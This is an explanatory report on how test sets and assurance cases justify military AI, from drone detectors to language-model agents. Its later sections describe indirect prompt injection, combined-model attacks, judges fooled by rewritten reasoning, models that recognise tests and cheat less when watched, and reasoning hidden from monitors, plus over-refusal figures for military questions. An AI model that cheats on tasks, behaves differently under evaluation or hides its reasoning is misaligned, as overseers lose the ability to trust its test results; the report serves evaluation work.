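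In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane. One of Waymo's driverless cars hit the pickup, and a few minutes later a second one hit it too. Waymo said its software had mispredicted the pickup's path because the pickup was facing one way and moving another. Both cars ran the same software, so both were prone to this error. The company updated its cars within weeks and recalled the software in 444 of them in February 2024. Waymo had already driven millions of miles and simulated far more, so either its tests had never included such a tow or the cars had passed on a version that was too easy.

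Defenders of test sets reply that a company can avoid repeating a failure by turning each incident into a test case. This works when the fix covers similar situations as well as the reported one. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software again because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. A stopped school bus is an obvious condition to test on American roads, but including a condition in a test set is not enough if the test cases lack the detail that causes the failure.

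Some causes of failure are unrelated to the images. Bateman and Manson discuss an attempt to move Maven's models from satellite imagery onto drones, using a large collection of pictures of Chinese ships. The models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson reports that automatic target recognition on these drones has not succeeded. She attributes this partly to the late arrival of the models and the difficulty of fitting them to many kinds of drone. These problems would appear only when someone tried to fly the complete system.

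## How is a test set justified to those who approve the system?

The official who approves a weapon will probably see a test score rather than the test images, and needs reasons to believe that the system would perform as well in the field. An assurance case gives those reasons in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use.

### How an assurance case works

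Assurance cases come from safety engineering. British offshore oil operators, for example, have had to write them since the 1990s. The writer starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims until a test result, an analysis or a record can support each one directly. This lets a reviewer challenge a particular step, such as a claim that the labels are correct when only the contractor's word supports it.

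Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose this approach for the US defence department, where several of them work. Their main claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will do its job without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in use. The work has three phases:

1. **Prepare.** The team writes the claims and decides what evidence it needs and how reviewers will accept or reject the case.
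2. **Establish.** The team tests the system, fixes problems and tests again until the reviewers accept the case.
3. **Maintain.** The team monitors the fielded system and reassesses it at intervals and after major changes. Retraining counts as a modification that the team has to manage.

One argument for a single assurance case covering both safety and security is that separate reviews can miss the same problem. In one example, security testers check the software for familiar flaws and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, but neither asks whether a printed patch could make the robot move dangerously.

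The framework is a research proposal, not department policy, and Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes would need more detail to use it. It also leaves developers to set the criteria for accepting the case and doesn't require an independent reviewer, so a developer could set criteria that its own case easily meets.

### A case for the drone's test set

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that the University of York published in 2021, gives more detail about data. It asks teams to write requirements for four properties:

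- **Relevance:** the data match the conditions in which the system will work.
- **Completeness:** the data cover the range of those conditions.
- **Accuracy:** the measurements and labels are correct.
- **Balance:** the team can justify how many examples it has of each kind.

AMLAS also calls for a log of how the team obtained the data and a written justification of the requirements. Its "verification data", which the developers don't see, correspond to the independent test set.

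Suppose the evaluators want approval for the claim that version 3 of the drone's detector, flown at 100 to 300 metres, finds at least 80% of vehicles for an operator searching for a convoy, and at least 70% of vehicles in snow. Four smaller claims support it: that the two percentages are right for the mission, that the test set is fit to measure them, that the results meet them, and that the unit will fly the version the evaluators tested.

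The test set has 2,400 vehicles from 120 flights, including 600 vehicles from 30 flights in snow. Weighted by expected use, recall is 86%. In snow it is 78%, with a 95% interval from 72% to 84% after allowing for similar results within a flight. The argument that the test set is fit for its purpose looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The images are relevant | Every flight used the drone's own camera at 100 to 300 metres | Evaluators could borrow only six of the ten vehicle types that the enemy uses |
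| The conditions are complete | All 54 pairs of conditions appear, plus 14 edge cases from a hazard analysis | Of 500 frames from recent missions, 15 showed something not on the list, such as smoke |
| The labels are accurate | Trackers recorded where the trucks were parked, and a second person checked the labels | The two sources disagreed about 2% of vehicles |
| The mix is balanced | A quarter of the vehicles are in snow, to give a precise result there, and the overall score corrects for this | Of the 30 snow flights, 27 were over forest |

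The unlisted conditions have little effect on the overall claim. If 3% of the vehicles in use appeared in such conditions and the detector missed them all, recall would fall from 86% to about 83%. The label errors are also tolerable. If the answer key left out 12 trucks in snow that the detector also missed, the detector's recall in snow would be 468 out of 612, or 76.5%, and the interval would still start at about 71%.

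The other two weak points should change the decision. If the four untested vehicle types make up 30% of the enemy's vehicles and the detector finds only half of them, overall recall falls to about 75%, which is below the requirement. The evaluators need to obtain those vehicles for testing or narrow the claim to the six types they tested. Only two of the snow flights were over towns, so the 78% result mainly reflects performance over snowy forest. An approving official could reasonably approve flights over snowy forest but not over snowy towns.

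The hardest objection to answer is that all four arguments compare the test set with a written operating domain, but in a war the enemy partly determines what the drone encounters. Better snow data won't resolve this, but the evaluators can add a separate claim about attacks, with its own evidence, and list conditions that would end the approval, such as a new enemy vehicle or a drop in recall on recent footage. These conditions limit how long a wrong assumption can last, though the first missions after a change would still be at risk.

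An assurance case can also become paperwork that doesn't test whether the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway, and that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open. Assigning a reviewer to find weak points, such as the 27 forest flights, is a better safeguard than writing a longer document.

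### What US rules require teams to document

Manual 5000.101 requires much of the material for an assurance case, though it doesn't require one by name. The test strategy must include data cards and model cards (short documents that describe a dataset or a trained model) and a description of how the team will develop and maintain both the shared and the independent test sets. The department's accreditation rules add a fourth record.

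| Document | Main contents | Example entry for the drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data card | Source, purpose and date of collection, labels, processing and known limits | "30 snow flights, 27 over forest" |
| Model card | Intended use, scores in different conditions and known shortcomings | "Recall 78% in snow, untested in fog" |
| Test-set maintenance plan | How the set will grow and who will look after it | "20 new flights each winter" |
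| Accreditation record | Version, intended use, criteria, results, limits and who made the decision | "Accepted for deciding whether to field version 3 in forest" |

Test plans must also explain how the test data relate to the training data, distinguish real from synthetic data, and state when and how often developers train the model. Another part of the manual tells program managers to develop cards only "as necessary", so a reluctant manager could argue against developing them. The AI guidebook treats a detailed model card as a good sign about a contractor, but testers still need to check the card against the data because the contractor wrote it.

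*DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) requires models, simulations and their associated data to be verified and validated throughout their lives and accredited for a specific intended use. In the guidebook's interpretation, verifying a test set means checking that the data are correct and usable, and validating it means checking that they suit the mission. The intended use includes the kind of decision the data will support, so images accredited for choosing between two detectors would need a new accreditation before anyone used them to decide whether to field one.

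The instruction also gives some outside agencies a role. For example, if the evaluators add simulated enemy trucks, the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether the simulation represents them properly. This helps check the relevance claim because the agency doesn't depend on the drone's success.

It is less clear how the rule applies to a trained detector. The instruction was written for modelling and simulation, defines a model as a representation of something, and never mentions machine learning. The guidebook applies it to trained models and the data used to build and test them. This is sensible, but the guidebook is only advice. In February 2025 it acknowledged that there was no official guidance for accrediting machine-learning models or data.

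There is little sign that this has changed. In July 2026 the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* list had no manual on accrediting training or test data for AI. The closest was Manual 5000.102, on accrediting simulations for operational and live-fire tests, which was issued in December 2024, before the guidebook. The department had published a manual on cyber developmental testing in February 2026, so it was still issuing new test rules. Individual services may have their own procedures, because the instruction leaves the details to them. Without a common procedure, two services could accept very different evidence for the same test set.

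### Aviation, cars, medicine and British defence

Civil regulators and standards bodies ask for similar evidence, with different emphases.

| Field | Document | What it asks of test data | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation | Concept paper from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency | Training, validation and test sets that are independent of one another, and evidence that the data represent the operating domain | Issue 2 came out in March 2024, and EASA proposed formal provisions in November 2025 |
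| Aviation | Joint standard ARP6983 / ED-324, from SAE and EUROCAE | Data requirements that engineers can trace through development and verification | Still a draft in 2025 |
| Road vehicles | ISO 21448 | Evidence that both known and unknown dangerous scenarios pose an acceptably low risk | Published in 2022 |
| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements, safety analysis, checks and maintenance for each dataset | Published in December 2024 as a specification, a step short of a full standard |
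| Road vehicles | UL 4600 | A safety case that covers the data, with independent assessment | Third edition published in 2023 |
| Medical devices | Guidance on AI-enabled software from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Test data independent of development data and representative of patients, with results for subgroups | Draft issued in January 2025 |
| British defence | JSP 936, Part 1 | Evidence from testing throughout the system's life, with data suited to the intended use | In force as a directive since November 2024 |

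None of these documents sets a general minimum for the number of test images or for accuracy. They leave both figures to the developer and the approving body, because figures that suit a braking system would not suit a tumour detector.

ISO 21448, the standard behind the emergency-braking calculation, covers harm caused by cars in which nothing has broken. Engineers using it sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are dangerous, then try to shrink both the known and unknown dangerous groups. They can test known dangers directly, but for unknown ones they need evidence from exploration, such as long drives or random simulations, and an argument that the remaining dangers are rare enough. The 15 unlisted frames in the drone's case are a small example of evidence from exploration.

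UL 4600 is closest in form to the drone's case. It lists topics that a safety case for an autonomous product has to address and lets developers explain why a topic doesn't apply. The list helps developers avoid overlooking hazards, although they can still address every topic badly. The ISO and UL documents are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires them.

The FDA's guidance on software that detects disease in medical images has some of the most practical advice on reusing test data. It suggests drawing test cases at random from a larger pool that grows over time, limiting how often each case appears, and logging who has access. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to withhold the independent set, but it makes adding to the set optional and doesn't limit reuse. The FDA often uses "validation" to mean the final evaluation, while machine-learning developers use it to mean tuning, which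 can confuse readers who compare the fields.

The FDA also lets a company submit a plan for future changes to a model, such as retraining. The plan describes the changes, how the company will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. A similar plan for the drone could allow retraining on new snow images, provided recall didn't fall in any named slice. A new camera would need separate approval unless the plan included it.

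British defence has used safety cases for longer than American defence, and its main safety standard for equipment already requires them. JSP 936 adds rules for AI, including named senior officers who are responsible for its proper use. The British approach is therefore closer to a written assurance case than the American one, but the officers still belong to the organisation that wants the system. In civil aviation and medicine, a regulator outside the company can refuse approval, whereas defence departments have to set up independent review within their own organisation.

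### Who can check the work

In the US, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is supposed to provide that distance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office in May 2025, saying that a review had found redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts reckless. The office has since regained some of its positions, and Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) lists Amy Henninger's nomination as the office's director.

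Programmes on the oversight list need the director's approval to depart from the procedures in Manual 5000.101, including those for the independent test set. The manual still applies to programmes that left when the list was shortened, but they no longer need this outside approval for exceptions. A detector on a small, cheap drone might never have been on the list.

A second group of checkers works for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose Responsible AI Division was meant to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, found problems with its workforce and with how offices worked together. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. At that time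 the department counted 378 uses of AI. The military services do most of the work on individual systems, so the division's three staff don't have to review every use, but they can give only limited help.

*Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the council in which offices share such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had faced problems that collaboration would have helped solve. GAO recommended that the department define the council's roles and meeting schedule, and that it address the staff shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations.

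GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirements for their project matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their project's outputs. The third phase of an assurance case depends on monitoring, so the people running those three projects may have no way to notice when their test results go out of date. These ten selected projects can't be used to estimate a rate for all 378.

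Hiring is harder because the department hasn't fully identified which of its people work on AI. Manual 5000.101 requires test teams to include AI experts, but a programme can't easily borrow experts the department hasn't identified. The department planned to assign codes to AI jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money to finish. In September 2025, GAO still listed its recommendation on identifying AI staff as open.

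### Faster testing and its critics

Supporters of lighter testing have a strong argument about duplicated work. Kapusta and colleagues write that separate reviews of safety, security and ethics can make developers repeat tests and write several versions of the same report. With a shared assurance case, each office could use the same evidence. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends giving testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that each programme doesn't have to build its own. It also recommends adapting test-safety rules to uncrewed systems, whose failures pose a different risk to human life. These changes would save time without removing evidence.

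As Kane and Chaudhry describe, the department's AI strategy of January 2026 created a board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not in statute. The strategy also required the department to adopt frontier AI models within 30 days of release. A department manual requires the independent test set and the data cards, so the board could presumably waive them. Congress's requirements for operational testing would still apply.

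Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers deserved to go, but they object that the department hasn't built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. They argue that a 30-day limit can defeat its own purpose, because operators learn not to trust a model when nobody has worked out where it fails, and then stop using it. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars, but they note that it assigned no office or money to the work. Supporters of fast adoption can reply that units also learn about failures by using a system, and that an enemy won't wait for a perfect test. This argument is more persuasive for a tool that sorts documents than for one that helps choose targets, because a targeting failure could kill soldiers or civilians.

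The drone's detector illustrates what a limit like the 30-day rule would require, although the rule wasn't written for it. At four flights a day, 120 test flights would take all 30 days, leaving no time to label the images, and a detector finished in June would not be tested over snow. If the evaluators already had an accredited test set, they could score the new version in an afternoon and spend the rest of the month flying over whatever had changed. People must collect and maintain that data before the new version arrives, so cutting evaluators to save time is likely to slow testing down or leave it undone.

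## Do these methods work for language models and AI agents?

The frontier models that the department wants to adopt within 30 days are mostly language models, which Manual 5000.101 doesn't cover. As of July 2026, the manual still excluded generative AI, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. The exclusion applies to networks like those that flew the XQ-58A, and to AI agents built on language models, which use databases and other software to carry out tasks in many steps. The department's general rules still require operational testing for these systems, but the manual's procedures for test data don't apply.

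The department is going ahead before those procedures are in place. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, whose agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*). The department promised "rigorous testing" in its announcement.

### What changes when a model writes text or takes many steps

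Suppose the drone platoon also gets an assistant that answers questions about its manuals and plans its search flights. Evaluators could describe the detector's conditions with four factors, but they have no agreed list of factors for a question like "Can we fly tonight?" The question might contain spelling mistakes, come with a forecast attached, or follow an hour of other conversation, and any of these could change the assistant's answer. Two evaluators would probably write different lists, and a test set that fully covered one list could leave large gaps in the other.

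Language models' answers are also harder to score. A picture either contains a truck or doesn't, but "Not before 2200, because of the wind" and a page of weather analysis could both be good answers to the same question. Experts can grade them, but slowly, so evaluators often use another language model as the judge, although it also makes mistakes.

Planning a flight also involves steps that depend on one another. If the assistant misreads a grid reference in the first of 20 steps, it may do the other 19 perfectly and still send the drone to the wrong valley, so the mission fails even though 95% of the steps were right. Scoring only the final plan isn't enough either, because the assistant might produce a good plan after opening a file it had no permission to read.

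### Military test sets for language models

Some of the most detailed public accounts come from EdgeRunner AI, a company whose language models run on soldiers' own devices. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, on 1.6 million question-and-answer records generated from military documents. The company then compared the trained model with GPT-5, one of the leading models at the time. All the authors work for the company.

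They divide test sets into three grades. Experts write every question and answer in a gold set without AI help. A silver set contains material that AI helped to produce and experts checked. No military expert has reviewed a bronze set. The table includes three more sets from a later study of refusals.

| Test set | Grade | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | Silver | 180 |
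| Combat medicine | Silver | 446 |
| Cyber operations | Gold | 142 |
| General military knowledge | Silver | 5,000 |
| Refusals, written by veterans | Gold | 221 |
| Refusals, generated by topic | Bronze | 1,047 |
| Refusals, generated as variations on the veterans' questions | Bronze | 1,500 |

A judge model graded the free-text answers to the first four sets. The company ran both models at three levels of reasoning effort, which gave 12 comparisons. EdgeRunner's model scored higher in three and lower in two, and the differences in the other seven were not statistically significant.

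Most of the ties are weak evidence for the "parity" claimed in the paper's subtitle. At medium effort, EdgeRunner's model made 32% more errors than GPT-5 on combat medicine and 39% more on cyber operations, and both results counted as ties because the test sets were so small. The company ran the 142 cyber questions three times, which shows how much the answers vary but adds no new questions. The paper also gives only relative error rates, so "32% more errors" could mean 13% wrong instead of 10%, or 53% instead of 40%.

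The silver questions came from a modified version of the pipeline that generated the training data. That may have favoured EdgeRunner's model, much as a random split of video frames favours a detector. The model's three wins and two losses were all on silver sets, so the results don't show whether it did.

The company keeps these sets private for national security reasons, although any US service member or civil servant can ask to audit them. Unlike independent test sets, they are hidden from nearly everyone except the developers.

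### Refusals, and what the knowledge tests missed

A model can refuse a question it is able to answer, because developers train most public models to avoid subjects such as weapons. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models and three EdgeRunner models. US Army veterans wrote the gold questions to be realistic, common and likely to be refused.

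Scoring took two stages. A program first looked for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a judge model decided whether the reply was a refusal, a deflection (a vague reply or a change of subject) or an admission that the model lacked the information. Blank replies had their own category. When used alone, the judge had often marked full answers as refusals because the subject triggered the judge's safety training.

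| Share of questions answered | Veterans' questions | Generated by topic | Generated variations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 67.1% | 86.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 6.4% | 53.7% |
| Command R+ | 17.5% | 56.7% | 69.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 15.9% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 4.3% | 22.1% |

EdgeRunner 20B, the model from the parity paper, answered 3% of the veterans' questions. A buyer who saw only its knowledge scores would not have expected this. Because the test set was deliberately hard, the 3% doesn't predict how often soldiers would get an answer in ordinary use.

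The generated variations ranked the models much as the veterans' questions did, with a correlation above 0.9, partly because the variations were based on those questions. But every model answered more of the variations, and two models that were one point apart on the veterans' questions were 27 points apart on the variations. The questions generated by topic were a poorer substitute. Some couldn't be answered, such as one about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment that didn't name a carrier. Generated questions are good enough for a quick comparison during development, but deciding whether to field a model requires the expert-written ones.

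Three judge models agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time, so the choice of judge hardly mattered. But all three could share the same mistakes, and FitzGerald and colleagues had not yet checked the models' judgments against human labels.

A larger weakness is that the benchmark gives credit for any answer, correct or not, and includes only questions that the researchers think a military model should answer. A model that also helped with an unlawful order would score just as well. This is like testing a truck detector only on pictures that contain trucks. Evaluators would need a matching set of requests that the model should refuse, written by lawyers as well as veterans.

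The study concludes that military models need deeper specialised training, which is EdgeRunner's business. The best result, 69.5%, came from a version of EdgeRunner's own model that the company had altered to refuse less often. With 221 questions, the margin of error is about six points, so the test can't reliably show whether that version or DeepSeek R1 is better.

### Test questions in the training data

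Contamination means that test questions, or close copies, were in the text a model trained on. If a model can answer 60% of questions it hasn't seen before, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68%.

For the 2025 test sets, FitzGerald and colleagues searched for exact matches with their training records, then for close matches, and removed the few they found. This method catches copies but can miss a question that has been completely reworded. The search also covered only the company's own 1.6 million records. A company that adapts somebody else's model usually can't search the far larger body of text that model was first trained on.

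Developers can legitimately train an assistant on the field manuals its test covers, because soldiers want it to know them, but training it on the test questions is cheating. To test whether the assistant can use a manual it has never seen, evaluators have to hold out whole manuals from training, just as they hold out whole flights for the detector.

A private test set stops being private once evaluators use it on a hosted model, because they have to send every question to the company that runs the model. A contract can forbid the company from keeping the questions, but the evaluators can't easily check that it complied. Running the model on government computers is safer. Evaluators can also write new questions after the model's training has ended, or change the details of old ones. If a published question asks how much fuel a convoy needs for 40 kilometres, asking about 70 kilometres will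 expose a model that has only memorised the answer.

### Testing agents in command and control

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and asked which of the practices' assumptions fail for agents that help commanders. One such assumption is that testers can hold the inputs fixed. An agent decides what to look up, so if testers jam a radar to measure the effect, the agent may consult different sources. Testers then need many runs to separate the effect of the jamming from the effect of the change in sources.

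The material the agent looks up can also contain instructions. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, an enemy plants a sentence in a document, and the agent follows it as if it were an order. This is similar to using a printed sheet against a drone, but the attacker only needs to write something the agent will read.

Testers also assume that they can group similar cases and test one from each group. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes two moves. A maintenance unit would change support areas, and the unit screening the main attack would leave an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who sampled only one case from that group could easily miss the disastrous move.

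The paper's main remedy is a bounded mission envelope. Testers declare the agent's role, the context and the assumptions, draw test scenarios from that declaration, and claim coverage only of what it contains. The idea comes from the operating domains of self-driving cars. For the platoon's assistant, the envelope might limit it to proposing search flights within ten kilometres using three named databases, and require a soldier to approve every flight. Software can enforce part of this by blocking the assistant from opening a fourth database.

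Richard and colleagues acknowledge that the idea may not transfer well. Engineers can list road types and speeds in advance, but an enemy will try to create situations that aren't on a commander's list. Developers might also declare a very narrow envelope, cover all of it and let users assume that the result applies more widely.

The paper contains no tests of its own. It infers most of the problems from how agents work, and classified programmes may already have solved some of them. It also leaves open whether an officer can supervise an agent well enough to catch its errors, although the department's promises of human oversight depend on this.

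Model judges are also a weak point. The paper cites studies in which their verdicts changed when testers reworded the grading instructions without changing the meaning. In another study it cites, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. The paper therefore recommends using judges to sort results and find cases worth a closer look, not for certification.

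Testing each agent separately doesn't show whether the agents are safe in combination. In one experiment, an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model can infer from the wording of a task that it is a test, and may then behave differently. The drone's detector processes a picture the same way whether it comes from a test or a mission.

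The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI warns that several properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The 96% figure doesn't show how far the test results were off, because a model can consider this possibility without acting on it.

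Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's agent safety tests and in similar real use. All six behaved less safely in the tests, so the tests understated their safety. Telling a model that it was in a test did not significantly change its scores, but telling it what the test was meant to measure moved them substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

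A newer model seems to react more strongly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, presented as tentative, using a task that tempted models to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%. This may fit with OpenAI's result, because the added line hints at the objective as well as revealing that the task is a test. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so a low cheating rate on obvious traps may not carry over to real work.

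Evaluators often learn that a model suspects it is being tested only because it writes this in its reasoning. That evidence is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best. A model that can do this could also recognise a test without mentioning it.

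Military exercises may be especially easy for a model to recognise as tests, because they have invented country names and empty message histories. One remedy is to test a new model on real requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers describe a method in which the new model continues real conversations with an earlier model, after identifying details have been removed. For the platoon, testers could take 1,000 recorded requests to the old assistant and see how the new one responds, which would also make the mix of requests realistic.

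This method can't help with a unit's first assistant, because there are no records yet. It is also harder to use with agents. If the new assistant queries a database that the old one never opened, there is no recorded reply, so the testers have to simulate one. OpenAI says it has extended the method to agents that use tools.

### Which methods carry over

Hazard analysis needs little change because it starts from commands and feedback and doesn't require a list of possible inputs. Metamorphic testing also works well. For example, testers can reword an order to search north of the river and check that the plan stays the same, as it should, then change "north" to "south" and check that the plan changes.

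The sample-size calculations still apply if evaluators count scenarios as well as runs. Suppose an agent completes 50 scenarios 20 times each without a failure. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 runs provide as much information as about 95 independent runs. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent runs.

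Attack testing applies only partly to language models. Evaluators still need a threat model, but a limit such as 8/255 per pixel has no good equivalent in text, where changing one word can reverse an order. Certificates of robustness to small pixel changes therefore don't help. A threat model for a language-model assistant would instead specify which documents and messages the enemy could write or alter.

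Pairwise coverage is less well supported here than it was for the detector. Richard and colleagues point out that nobody has validated its basic premise for assemblies of agents. Pairwise coverage can still reveal gaps in a declared envelope.

Retesting each new version isn't enough for an agent with a memory. The detector stays the same until somebody retrains it, but the assistant may behave differently after a month of storing notes, even though its version number hasn't changed. One option in the paper is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed, and regularly give the frozen copy and the current agent the same sample of real requests. If they disagree on 2% of requests in the first week and 15% in the tenth, the agent needs retesting.
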